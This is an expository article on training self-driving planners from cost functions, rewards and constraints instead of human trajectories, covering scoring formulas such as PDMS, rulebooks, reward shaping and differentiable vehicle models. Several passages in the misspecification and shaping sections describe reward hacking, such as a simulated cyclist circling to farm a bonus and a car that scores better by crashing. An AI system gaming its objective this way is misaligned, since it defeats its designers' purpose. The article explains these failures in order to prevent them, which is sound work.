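# Training autonomous driving planners without labels, from costs, rewards and constraints

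## What it means to train a driving planner without labels

A self-driving car's planner decides how the car will move over the next few seconds. In the traditional design, the modular pipeline, perception software finds the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in the sensor data, prediction software estimates where the other road users will go, the planner picks a motion for the car, and a controller converts that motion into steering, throttle and brake commands. In an end-to-end system, one neural network maps sensor data directly to driving actions, so planning has to happen inside the network. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from the modular pipeline towards end-to-end systems.

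Suppose a delivery van is parked in the lane on a narrow two-way street, and a car is approaching from the other end. The planner must decide whether to stop behind the van or pull out across the centre line before the other car arrives. If it pulls out, it must also decide how much room to leave in case a van door opens, how fast to pass, and when to return to its own side. It outputs a trajectory, which is a list of positions and headings at fixed times, usually covering a few seconds.

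Engineers have long treated planning as an optimisation problem. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the classical approach, in which designers write a function that assigns a cost to every possible trajectory, and an algorithm searches for the one with the lowest cost each time the car has to plan. Such a function needs a great deal of hand-tuning to produce human-like driving. A neural planner can instead compute a trajectory directly from the scene, without a search, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The optimisation then happens during training, and designers need a way to tell good weights from bad ones.

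### Copying a driver or scoring a trajectory

Imitation learning uses recordings of people driving. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

where $o_i$ is what the car observed in scene $i$, $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the trajectory that a network with weights $\theta$ produces for that scene, and $y_i$ is the label, here the trajectory the human driver took. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between the two. For the street with the van, somebody must have driven past that van, or one much like it, and the planner learns to do as that driver did.

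Gradient descent minimises the loss. For each batch of scenes, the computer calculates the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$, where $\eta$ sets the step size, and repeats this on the next batch.

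Nothing in that procedure requires a human trajectory inside $\mathcal{L}$. Unsupervised training drops $y_i$ and minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(o_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

where $J$ is an objective function, a formula that gives any trajectory a number using only the scene and the trajectory itself. In effect the cost function of classical planning comes back, and the optimisation over it happens once, during training, instead of at every moment on the road. Many papers call the method self-supervised. Kicki, Gawron and Skrzypczyski (2020), in *A Self-Supervised Learning Approach to Rapid Path Planning for Car-Like Vehicles*, used it for parking and overtaking manoeuvres, to avoid the labour of gathering data from human drivers. Their training set held 15,432 pairs of start and goal states and no paths to copy. The loss penalised collisions, bends tighter than the car could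 steer, and paths that ended where the car could no longer reach its goal.

The shortage of rare scenes is a much stronger reason to train without labels than saving labour. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, give the example of a child running onto the road, which nobody can stage with a real car and which ordinary recordings almost never contain. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, argue from this shortage for training on rewards alone. Careful drivers make the problem worse in a way, because demonstrations without mistakes also contain no corrections, a difficulty that *SAFER* (2026) traces through earlier research on imitation. A planner that drifts slightly off the lane centre reaches a position that the human drivers seldom occupied, drifts a little further, and may end up off the road.

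The other complaint is that a good trajectory need not match the recorded one. If the human driver waited behind the van, a planner that passes it safely and with time to spare scores badly on distance from the recording. *NAVSIM* (2024) raises this objection to displacement error, the average distance between a planned trajectory and the human one. The measure can also miss bad driving. Yang and colleagues note that two trajectories can be equally far from the expert's even though one of them brakes and accelerates hard for no reason. Kicki, Gawron and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Experience for Rapid Generation of Local Car Maneuvers*, give a worse example, in which the car cannot drive the path closer to the reference but the farther path is fine.

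Imitation has a large advantage, though, because nobody has to write down what good driving is. Xu and colleagues regard it as a fast way to give a network a sense of normal driving, which other methods can then refine. The post-training methods that Yang and colleagues survey start with an imitation-trained planner and improve it with rewards, comparisons or a stronger teacher. Training from an objective function alone, with no imitation stage, is harder.

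### The terms of an objective

Designers build objective functions from a few kinds of terms, including costs and rewards. A cost is a quantity that training should make small, such as the harshness of braking, and a reward is one it should make large, such as distance covered along the route. The two differ only in sign. For example, Kicki and colleagues define the reward in their second planner as the negative of the loss.

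A constraint is a condition that must hold, rather than a quantity to trade against others. Not hitting the van is a constraint, and no amount of progress down the street should justify breaking it. Some rules are less strict. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, treat the speed limit as a soft constraint, which the car should normally respect but may break to avoid a crash, whereas a collision ends the training episode immediately.

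A heuristic is a rule of thumb about driving well, which designers add to make learning easier. A typical one is "Keep to the lane centre", which is wrong while the car is getting round a van. Jaeger and colleagues observe that many driving rewards rely on heuristics. These rewards rise as the car approaches a "desired" speed, position and heading, which come from handwritten rules or even human labels. The weaknesses of those rules can limit how well the trained planner drives.

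A policy, written $\pi_\theta$ in the formulas above, is the learned mapping from what the planner observes to what it does. A rollout is the sequence of states that follows when a vehicle model or a simulator applies the planned actions. If the network outputs "steer left two degrees, hold the speed", the rollout shows where the car will be a second later, and a collision cost can be computed from that position.

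Rollouts can be open-loop or closed-loop, and results from one do not automatically carry over to the other. In nuPlan's open-loop mode, the simulated car follows the recorded human trajectory whatever the planner proposes, and the test compares the proposal with the recording. In closed-loop mode, the car follows the planner's output, so a poor decision changes the situation the planner faces next. Low error on recorded data is therefore necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability, according to *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026).

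Most of the experiments on label-free planners take place in three environments:

- CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban driving, with artist-made towns, traffic, pedestrians and weather.
- nuPlan is a dataset of 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, together with a simulator that can replay those scenes or let them unfold differently.
- NAVSIM is a benchmark built on nuPlan recordings, in which the planner commits to a single four-second trajectory, the other road users move as they did in reality, and a rule-based formula, the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), grades the outcome.

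There are three main ways to train a network from an objective function. The first is differentiation. If the objective and the vehicle model are both smooth formulas, gradient descent can work backwards through them from the score to the weights, as in Kicki and colleagues' planners. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the planner tries actions in a simulator, collects rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat well-rewarded actions, so it needs no formula linking each action to its consequences. The third is rule-based scoring, in which a program grades every trajectory in a fixed list for each training scene, and the network learns to pick those with high grades.

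### Degrees of label-freeness

"Without labels" means, strictly, without a target trajectory for each scene. A good deal of other human work may remain.

Labels can still enter through the description of the scene. An objective function cannot penalise leaving the road unless something specifies where the road is. nuPlan supplies maps that people annotated by hand, while software labels the moving objects and infers the state of the traffic lights from how vehicles behave. Jaeger and colleagues give their planner perfect knowledge of its surroundings from the simulator, which requires no labelling but leaves out the errors that a real perception system would make.

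Recorded scenes also reflect human choices. Every nuPlan scene begins in a situation that a human driver got into. NAVSIM then discards scenes in which the human trajectory scores below 0.8 out of 1, to remove faulty annotations and guarantee that an acceptable solution exists. This filter applies to both training and test scenes, so a planner trained on them depends on human trajectories it has never seen. Some of the discarded scenes may be ones that the human driver handled badly, where an objective function could have helped a planner do better.

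Human driving can also influence a planner through its candidate motions or reference points. Li and colleagues use no demonstration for any individual scene, but their list of trajectories comes from clustering nuPlan driving data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Differentiable Constraint-Aware Motion Planning Module for Unsupervised Trajectory Optimization*, call their training unsupervised because it uses no recorded future trajectories. But their loss penalises distance from target waypoints one, two and three seconds ahead, which are predicted by an upstream driving model. If that model learned by imitation, as most end-to-end driving models do, the planner still learns indirectly from human trajectories. Kicki and colleagues' second planner also has reference paths, but a search algorithm generates them, and the loss uses them only to draw a colliding path back towards free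 space. The network can therefore find shorter or smoother paths than its references.

At the far end of the scale, the label returns in full inside the reward. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, train a small network by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on how close the car stays to the logged human driver. Its position term is

$$r_t^{\text{pos}} = \exp\left(-\alpha_1\,\frac{\delta_t}{\kappa_t+\epsilon}\right)$$

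where $\delta_t$ is the distance between the car and the place where the human driver was at the same moment, and $\kappa_t$ is how far the human moved during that time step, which allows more slack at higher speeds. The constant $\alpha_1$ sets how quickly the reward falls off, and the tiny $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when the human was standing still. The term equals 1 when the two positions coincide and sinks towards 0 as they separate. A similar term compares speeds, and the full reward is a weighted average of the two. The other road users replay their recorded movements, because if they reacted to the car, the human's trajectory would no longer be a sensible reference.

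Canevaro and colleagues correctly describe this as closed-loop imitation learning. A planner that passes the van safely where the human waited would still lose reward. So a planner trained with reinforcement learning was not necessarily trained without labels, because it may still have learned from human trajectories.

The experiment also suggests that much of imitation's problem with compounding errors comes from open-loop training, and that this can be fixed while keeping the labels. On a nuPlan test with reactive traffic, the same network scored 32.36 out of 100 after ordinary imitation of recorded actions and 86.51 after training with the distance reward. Both versions learned from human driving, so the labels cannot explain the gap. Rare scenes, and scenes with several good answers, remain the better reasons for training without labels.

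### Misspecified objectives

A recorded trajectory reflects everything the driver cared about, including things nobody would think to list, whereas an objective function contains only what its designers wrote. Designers cannot measure "drives well" directly, so they train the planner to optimize a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for good driving.

An objective is misspecified when the behaviour that scores best is not the behaviour its designers wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for minimising visible clutter and might hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. Researchers use the term reward hacking for behaviour like this, which earns a high score but defeats the objective's purpose.

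*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts the errors into three types. In misweighting, the proxy covers the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. If progress has too much weight, for example, the car squeezes past the parked van at speed. In an ontological error, the proxy uses the wrong quantity to measure the right concept. Measuring the gap between two vehicles from their centres, for instance, makes a long van seem farther away than it is. In an error of scope, the proxy applies the measure to too small a domain. If the objective checks for collisions over only four seconds, a plan that pulls out and hits the oncoming car in the fifth second receives no collision penalty.

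*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a formal version of the worry from Skalse and colleagues, who call a true reward and its proxy "hackable" if some policy ranks strictly higher than another under the proxy but strictly lower under the true reward. Almost any practical driving objective will probably meet that condition, since one such pair is enough. The definition doesn't cover whether training will arrive at the worse policy, or how badly that policy would drive.

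## Combining costs, rewards, heuristics and constraints into one objective

Nearly every driving objective has terms for safety and progress, and many add terms for comfort and traffic rules. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorted published driving rewards into these four categories. It found few industry standards that designers could take definitions from, so research groups had mostly written their own formulas.

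### Safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules

The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for a collision. The penalty is the same for a scrape at walking pace as for a crash at full speed, so some designers scale it with the speed $v$ at impact, as in $-x(v^2+0.5)$, where $x$ is a constant. With $v$ in metres per second, this term is $-4.5x$ at 2 m/s and $-100.5x$ at 10 m/s. Both versions are zero unless the car hits something, so neither penalises a near miss.

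Time-to-collision (TTC) separates the two. It is the number of seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and heading. For a car closing on an object straight ahead, it equals the gap divided by the closing speed. A typical penalty is

$$r_{\text{safety}} = \begin{cases} -1/\text{TTC} & \text{if } \text{TTC} < t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $t$ is the threshold below which the situation counts as risky. With a threshold of three seconds, a car driving at 10 m/s towards a parked van loses 0.5 points when it is 20 metres away and 1 point at 10 metres. Two cars creeping along in a queue at the same speed lose nothing, however close they are. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer TTC to plain distance for this reason, since a short gap is not always dangerous.

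A progress term could simply reward arrival, but then the planner would get no feedback along the way. Most designers pay for speed or distance at every step instead, and a car can collect that reward while driving away from its destination. Straight-line distance to the goal is also a poor measure, because roads bend. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend distance along the route:

$$r_{\text{progress}} = s_{t+1} - s_t$$

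where $s_t$ is how far along its route the car is at step $t$. The score in *NAVSIM* turns route distance into a ratio. It divides the plan's progress by the progress that PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, could make in the same scene without colliding or leaving the road, and it caps the result at 1. Driving faster than that earns nothing extra.

Comfort terms usually limit acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes:

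$$j(t) = \frac{\mathrm{d}a(t)}{\mathrm{d}t}$$

A car that goes from steady speed to braking at 3 m/s² in half a second has an average jerk of magnitude 6 m/s³. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measures harshness by the largest absolute jerk along the trajectory. Benchmarks tend to be coarser. For comfort, NAVSIM only checks whether acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits. Comfort can conflict with safety, because a penalty on hard braking still applies when the car needs to brake hard. Nine of the reward designs in the 2024 review left comfort out.

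For traffic rules, the main choice is how to count a violation. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, take a speed limit of 45 km/h as their example. A rule that outputs 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise is of little use once the car has to break the limit for a good reason, since it gives no incentive to speed less. They suggest multiplying the time spent above the limit by the largest excess:

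$$r(x) = T_{>45}(x)\,\big(v_{\max}(x) - 45\big)$$

Driving above the limit for six seconds with a peak of 55 km/h then has a cost of 60, and driving above it for two seconds with a peak of 50 km/h has a cost of 10.

### Weighted sums

Most of the designs in the 2024 review simply add the terms up, often without weights. A plain sum still has an exchange rate between its terms, but the units set it. If progress is in metres and jerk in m/s³, one metre of progress makes up for one unit of jerk. Measuring progress in kilometres would make the same metre worth a thousand times less. A weighted sum puts the exchange rate where designers can see and adjust it:

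$$r = w_{\text{s}}\,r_{\text{safety}} + w_{\text{p}}\,r_{\text{progress}} + w_{\text{c}}\,r_{\text{comfort}} + w_{\text{r}}\,r_{\text{rules}}$$

Choosing the weights is hard. Abouelazm and colleagues found no intuitive guidelines for balancing the terms, and the best balance may differ between a motorway merge and a side street. Some researchers estimate the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would make an expert's recorded driving optimal, but the objective then depends on human trajectories again.

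Practice had not changed much by 2026. Yang and colleagues describe two common kinds of rule-based reward: a benchmark score used unchanged, and a sum of hand-designed components. They report that designers usually tune the weights by hand. They also warn that a planner can raise its combined score by exploiting an easy component without driving better overall, and recommend looking at each component separately.

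A more basic problem with using a weighted sum for constraints is that each violation adds only a finite penalty, which a plan can offset with large enough gains on other terms.

### Gates and the PDM score

A gate is a factor that multiplies the rest of the score. It equals 1 while the plan respects a constraint and drops to 0 when the plan breaks it, so no amount of progress can compensate. NAVSIM's score, PDMS, combines two gates with a weighted average:

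$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC stands for "no at-fault collision" and DAC for "drivable area compliance", meaning the car stays on the road. EP is ego progress, the ratio described above, where "ego" means the car under control. TTC is 1 if the time-to-collision stays above a threshold throughout the four seconds and 0 otherwise, and C is the pass-or-fail comfort check.

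Suppose two plans for getting past the parked van both have full marks for TTC and comfort, and neither hits anything. Plan A stays on the road, waits for a gap in the traffic and makes half the possible progress. Plan C drives over the pavement and makes all of it. With gates, the scores are

$$\text{A}: \; 1 \times 1 \times \frac{5(0.5) + 5 + 2}{12} = 0.792 \qquad\qquad \text{C}: \; 1 \times 0 \times \frac{5 + 5 + 2}{12} = 0$$

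Now suppose that staying on the road is an ordinary term of weight 2 in the average. The weights then add up to 14, and plan C wins:

$$\text{A}: \; \frac{2.5 + 5 + 2 + 2}{14} = 0.821 \qquad\qquad \text{C}: \; \frac{5 + 5 + 2 + 0}{14} = 0.857$$

The penalty for leaving the road is 2 points here and a full unit of progress adds 5, so a plan scores higher by using the pavement whenever that gains it more than 0.4 units of progress. Plan A wins in this example once the off-road weight exceeds 2.5. For plans that stay on the road to beat every possible plan that leaves it, the weight would have to exceed 12, the most that the other three terms can contribute together.

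A gate achieves the same result without tuning, but it also erases differences between bad plans. If every plan a network proposes in a difficult scene leaves the road, they all score zero, even one that strays by ten centimetres. Training methods that compare several plans for the same scene depend on differences in reward, as Yang and colleagues note, so they learn little from such a group. The collision gate in PDMS is slightly more graded, falling to 0 for hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian but to 0.5 for hitting a static object. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, defend multiplication by arguing that most components are pass-or-fail anyway and that a collision should have a large effect on the final score.

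Apart from its gates, PDMS is still a weighted sum, so a gain on one term can offset a loss on another. Failing the TTC check lowers the score by 5/12, exactly as much as making no progress at all. A car that stands still safely and comfortably when it could have driven on scores 0.583. *NAVSIM* takes the weights from the PDM-Closed planner and a 2023 planning competition, and reports that the top three entries in its own 2024 competition would have kept their places under equal weights. This result is reassuring about ranking finished planners, but it is weaker evidence about training, where the planner's behaviour can shift towards whatever the weights favour.

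The weights 5, 5 and 2 have become the default, and *ReactDrive* still used them in November 2026. Not all planners trained on the score use them. Zhu and colleagues mention one, Qwen-Drive, whose training reward weighted progress, TTC and comfort at 6, 4 and 2 and added a term for staying near the recorded human trajectory.

PDMS leaves out some obvious rules, such as stopping at red lights. The extended version, EPDMS, adds two gates and two averaged terms:

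$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TLC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

*SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes out both formulas in this form, and *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) gives plain definitions of the new components.

| Component | What it checks | PDMS | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | No collision for which the car is at fault | gate | gate |
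| DAC | The car stays on the drivable area | gate | gate |
| DDC | The car does not drive against the traffic direction | – | gate |
| TLC | The car obeys traffic lights | – | gate |
| EP | Progress along the route | weight 5 | weight 5 |
| TTC | Time-to-collision stays above a threshold | weight 5 | weight 5 |
| C | Acceleration and jerk stay within limits | weight 2 | weight 2 |
| LK | The car does not stay far from the lane centre for long (off at intersections) | – | weight 2 |
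| EC | Successive plans agree in acceleration and jerk | – | weight 2 |

The direction gate can penalise the car behind the van for overtaking, because pulling out across the centre line means driving briefly against the direction of traffic. Cao and colleagues use a filter that ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. The filter also protects planners from errors in the map and the annotations. But human driving is not always safe, and the filter may hide real failures, as they acknowledge. It also doesn't help if the human waited behind the van, so a planner that overtakes safely can still lose half or all of its score.

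With the filter on, EPDMS depends on a recorded human trajectory, which is a label, so Li and colleagues switch the filter off when they use EPDMS as a training reward. They subtract a further 0.2 when a plan breaks the extended-comfort limits relative to the plan the network preferred a moment earlier, to penalize inconsistency more than the benchmark does.

### Priority orderings

Designers can also avoid weights by ranking the rules. Censi and colleagues, who worked at the self-driving company nuTonomy, call such a ranking a rulebook. Each rule is a function that takes an outcome, meaning the movements of everyone in the scene, and returns a number for how badly that outcome violates the rule, with 0 for full compliance. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule $r$ that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, some higher-ranked rule $r'$ favours $x$:

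$$r(x) > r(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } r' \text{ ranked above } r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In the simplest rulebook example, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. If an oncoming vehicle occupies the other lane, both options end in a collision, and a rulebook that ranks avoiding at-fault collisions above avoiding other collisions keeps the car in its lane.

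Another of their examples resembles the case of the parked van. The car can stop behind the obstacle, squeeze past inside its own lane, or leave more room by crossing the lane boundary, on a shorter or a longer path. Not getting stuck ranks highest and path length lowest. Keeping to the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle rank in between, with neither above the other. Under this rulebook, any way past is better than stopping, and the shorter wide path is better than the longer one, but squeezing past and crossing over are deliberately left unranked. A developer, or a regulator in a particular country, can settle this later by ranking lane keeping higher, so that the car squeezes past, or clearance higher, so that it crosses the boundary.

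Rulebooks rank plans without rejecting any as infeasible, so when every option is bad, the ranking still identifies the least bad one. For example, the rule for unavoidable collisions with people measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so the car brakes as hard as it can even when it cannot stop in time. PDMS, in contrast, gives the same score, zero, to all plans that leave the road.

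Ranking the rules in a single list makes the objective rigid. The ordering is lexicographic, meaning that a rule matters only when all higher-ranked rules are tied. If clearance ranks above distance, one centimetre of extra clearance outweighs any saving in distance. Treating differences below a threshold as ties softens this, but Abouelazm and colleagues point out that designers then have to tune the thresholds by hand.

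Rulebooks are also hard to use in training, because gradient descent requires a number and a rulebook only gives an order. For pass-or-fail rules, sufficiently large weights can reproduce the order, as the weight above 12 did for staying on the road. For rules that vary continuously, no function that outputs a single real number can reproduce a strict lexicographic order exactly. Censi and colleagues avoided the problem by using rulebooks with a search algorithm that compares candidate paths while the car drives. The 2024 review recommends rulebooks as a basis for future rewards, but this is a proposal rather than a report of successful training.

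### Ending the episode

Reinforcement learning offers another way to treat a constraint, because training consists of episodes and a violation can end one. The planner learns to maximise its return, the sum of all its future rewards:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If a car earns 1 point per step for making progress and $\gamma$ is 0.99, an endless drive is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ points. Jaeger and colleagues end episodes at a collision. This acts like a gate that closes partway through the drive, because the car keeps the points it earned before the crash and gets none afterwards.

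This holds only if the remaining rewards are positive. Suppose the car loses 1 point for every step in which it stands still, and a static obstacle blocks the road. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting for $n$ steps loses $100(1 - 0.99^n)$ points, which passes 50 after 69 steps, or about seven seconds at ten steps per second. If a crash loses 50 points and ends the episode, the car scores better by crashing at once than by waiting longer than that, ignoring any reward it could collect once the road clears. Abouelazm and colleagues describe this failure, citing earlier work by Knox and colleagues that showed common progress terms can make driving into the obstacle the higher-scoring choice.

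### Heuristics as shaping rewards

Some rewards are too rare to learn from. A planner rewarded only for reaching its destination may drive at random for a very long time before it gets a reward. Designers therefore add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for steps that look helpful, such as getting closer to the goal or returning to the lane centre. They often add heuristics to an objective this way. The planner trains on the sum of the original and shaping rewards, but only the original reward reflects what the designers want.

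The standard cautionary example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which a simulated cyclist was trained with a bonus for progress towards a goal. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly without reaching the goal, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026).

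For example, suppose a car on a roundabout is 100 metres from its goal and gets 1 point for every metre it moves closer, but loses none for moving away. Driving straight to the goal earns 100 points. If the roundabout is 20 metres across, each lap takes the car up to 20 metres closer and back again, which earns about 20 points. After six laps, the car has more points than it would have earned by driving straight to the goal.

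The obvious repair is to charge for moving away as much as the bonus pays for coming closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising each state $s$ is, and pays the discounted change in potential whenever the car moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

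Adding up these payments along a trajectory, with the usual discounting, gives

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})\big]$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every other term in the middle. Only the two ends are left:

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

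The term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ approaches zero if the drive goes on forever and the potential is bounded, and it equals zero if the drive ends in a final state with zero potential. In both cases, shaping changes the return of every trajectory starting from $s_0$ by $-\Phi(s_0)$, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states. The car's actions don't affect its starting state, so shaping cannot change the ranking of its options.

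On the roundabout, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so it is $-100$ at the start and 0 at the goal. A car that drives straight there collects 100 points of shaping. A car that circles forever also collects 100 in the long run, so the original reward for arriving determines which behavior is better. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any addition other than potential-based shaping can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

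The same method can make "keep to the lane centre" harmless. Suppose the car moves out by 2 metres to pass the van, stays there for four seconds and returns. With ten steps per second, a cost of 1 point per metre of offset at each step totals about 80 points, which may be enough to keep the car waiting behind the van. If the potential is instead minus the offset, and discounting is negligible, the car loses 2 points moving out and regains them moving back, so the manoeuvre has no net cost. The planner still gets feedback at every step about where cars normally belong.

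According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the guarantee covers tasks that never end and tasks with an absorbing state, which the system never leaves once it enters. If designers cut episodes off after a fixed time and ignore the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, the planner can increase its total reward by being in a high-potential state at the cutoff. The 1999 result also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training, whereas many current methods revise their shaping rewards as the planner learns. Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee in 2012 to potentials that change over time, as Bahrpeyma recounts. There is much less theory on whether shaping makes learning faster. The guarantee also preserves any faults in the original reward, so a collision penalty that was too small before shaping remains too small.

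Many heuristics in driving objectives do not have this form. Lane keeping in EPDMS is an ordinary term with a weight of 2, so it can change which plan scores highest. A plan that spends too long away from the lane centre while passing the van loses 2/16 of the score. Even if the direction gate does not lower its score and the plans are otherwise equal, passing scores higher than waiting only when it gains more than 0.4 in progress.

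## Training by differentiating the objective through the planned motion

Training by differentiation requires calculating how a small change in each of the network's weights would change the cost of the planned motion. The network receives a scene and outputs either a path or a series of controls, meaning accelerations and steering angles. If it outputs controls, a vehicle model converts them into positions. The objective gives those positions a cost, and the computer works backwards from the cost to the weights using the chain rule:

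$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial s}\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial u}\cdot\frac{\partial u}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $u$ for the controls, $s$ for the positions and $J$ for the cost. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights.

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s and must travel no more than 18 metres in the next 3 seconds. The network outputs a constant deceleration $a$ in m/s², so the car covers $30 - 4.5a$ metres in that time. The cost is the square of any excess over 18 metres, which is $(12 - 4.5a)^2$ when the car goes too far.

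An untrained network might output $a = 0$, which takes the car 12 metres too far. There, the cost rises at a rate of $2 \times 12 = 24$ per extra metre, and each extra m/s² of braking shortens the distance by 4.5 metres, so more braking lowers the cost at a rate of $24 \times 4.5 = 108$ per m/s². The last factor, $\partial u/\partial\theta$, describes how each weight affects the braking. The computer gets it from the network itself, and no step requires anyone to supply the correct braking.

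### The kinematic bicycle model

The usual vehicle model is the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another. *Differentiable Dynamics for Autonomous Micro-Mobility Navigation* (2026) gives its equations as

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\psi, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\psi, \qquad \dot{\psi} = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta, \qquad \dot{v} = a$$

where $(x, y)$ is the position, $\psi$ the heading, $v$ the speed, $\delta$ the steering angle and $L$ the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. In these equations $a$ is acceleration, so braking is negative. A computer applies them in short time steps $\Delta t$:

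$$\begin{aligned} v_{t+1} &= \max(0,\ v_t + \Delta t\,a_t) \\ x_{t+1} &= x_t + \Delta t\,v_t\cos\psi_t \\ \psi_{t+1} &= \psi_t + \Delta t\,\frac{v_{t+1}\tan\delta_t}{L} \end{aligned}$$

The update for $y$ is the same as for $x$, with a sine in place of the cosine. All these operations are differentiable except at the kink where the speed reaches zero.

Repeating the update produces a rollout, in which an early control affects every later position. If a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase travelling at 10 m/s steers by an extra 0.01 radians, about half a degree, for a tenth of a second, its heading changes by 0.0036 radians. Three seconds later the car is about 11 centimetres further to the side. If that puts it closer to a parked van, the chain rule relates the increase in cost to the original steering command through all thirty steps.

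The model also rules out some impossible motions. *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (2019) built similar equations into the end of a network that predicts how other vehicles will move, and clipped the controls to an allowed range. Such a network cannot predict that a car will slide sideways or turn on the spot.

But the bicycle model ignores skidding. According to *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018), the model is valid as long as lateral acceleration stays below $0.5\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient of the road and $g$ is gravitational acceleration. On a bend with a radius of 20 metres, that allows about 10 m/s if $\mu$ is 1 and 7 m/s if $\mu$ is 0.5. Above that speed, a plan can have a low cost in training even though a real car couldn't follow it.

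### When a comfort term causes a violation

Now add a comfort cost to the braking example, so that training minimises

$$(12 - 4.5a)^2 + w\,a^2$$

while the car exceeds the limit. Stopping within the limit takes braking of at least 2.67 m/s². Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$a = \frac{108}{40.5 + 2w}, \qquad \text{overshoot} = \frac{24w}{40.5 + 2w}\ \text{metres}$$

With $w = 1$, the best braking is 2.54 m/s² and the car goes 0.57 metres too far. With $w = 0.1$, it still goes 0.06 metres too far. The overshoot disappears only when $w$ is zero, because the slope of the squared penalty approaches zero as the car nears the limit, while the comfort term still rewards braking less. Training found the minimum of the objective in both cases, so the violation comes from the objective.

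A designer could set the limit at 17 metres to keep the car within 18. With $w = 1$, the car would then travel 17.6 metres. But the margin needed depends on the speed, the weight and the time available, so a fixed margin will be too small in some scenes and larger than necessary in others.

Penalties that are zero while the car obeys a rule and grow with the size of the violation are common. *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (2022) uses them for red lights and for safe distances to other road users. *Unsupervised Path Regression Networks* (2020) instead defines collision and length costs for robot paths so that the lowest-cost path is guaranteed to be collision-free, with no weight to tune. The guarantee applies only to the lowest-cost path, which a trained network may not find in every scene.

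### An early planner trained without labels

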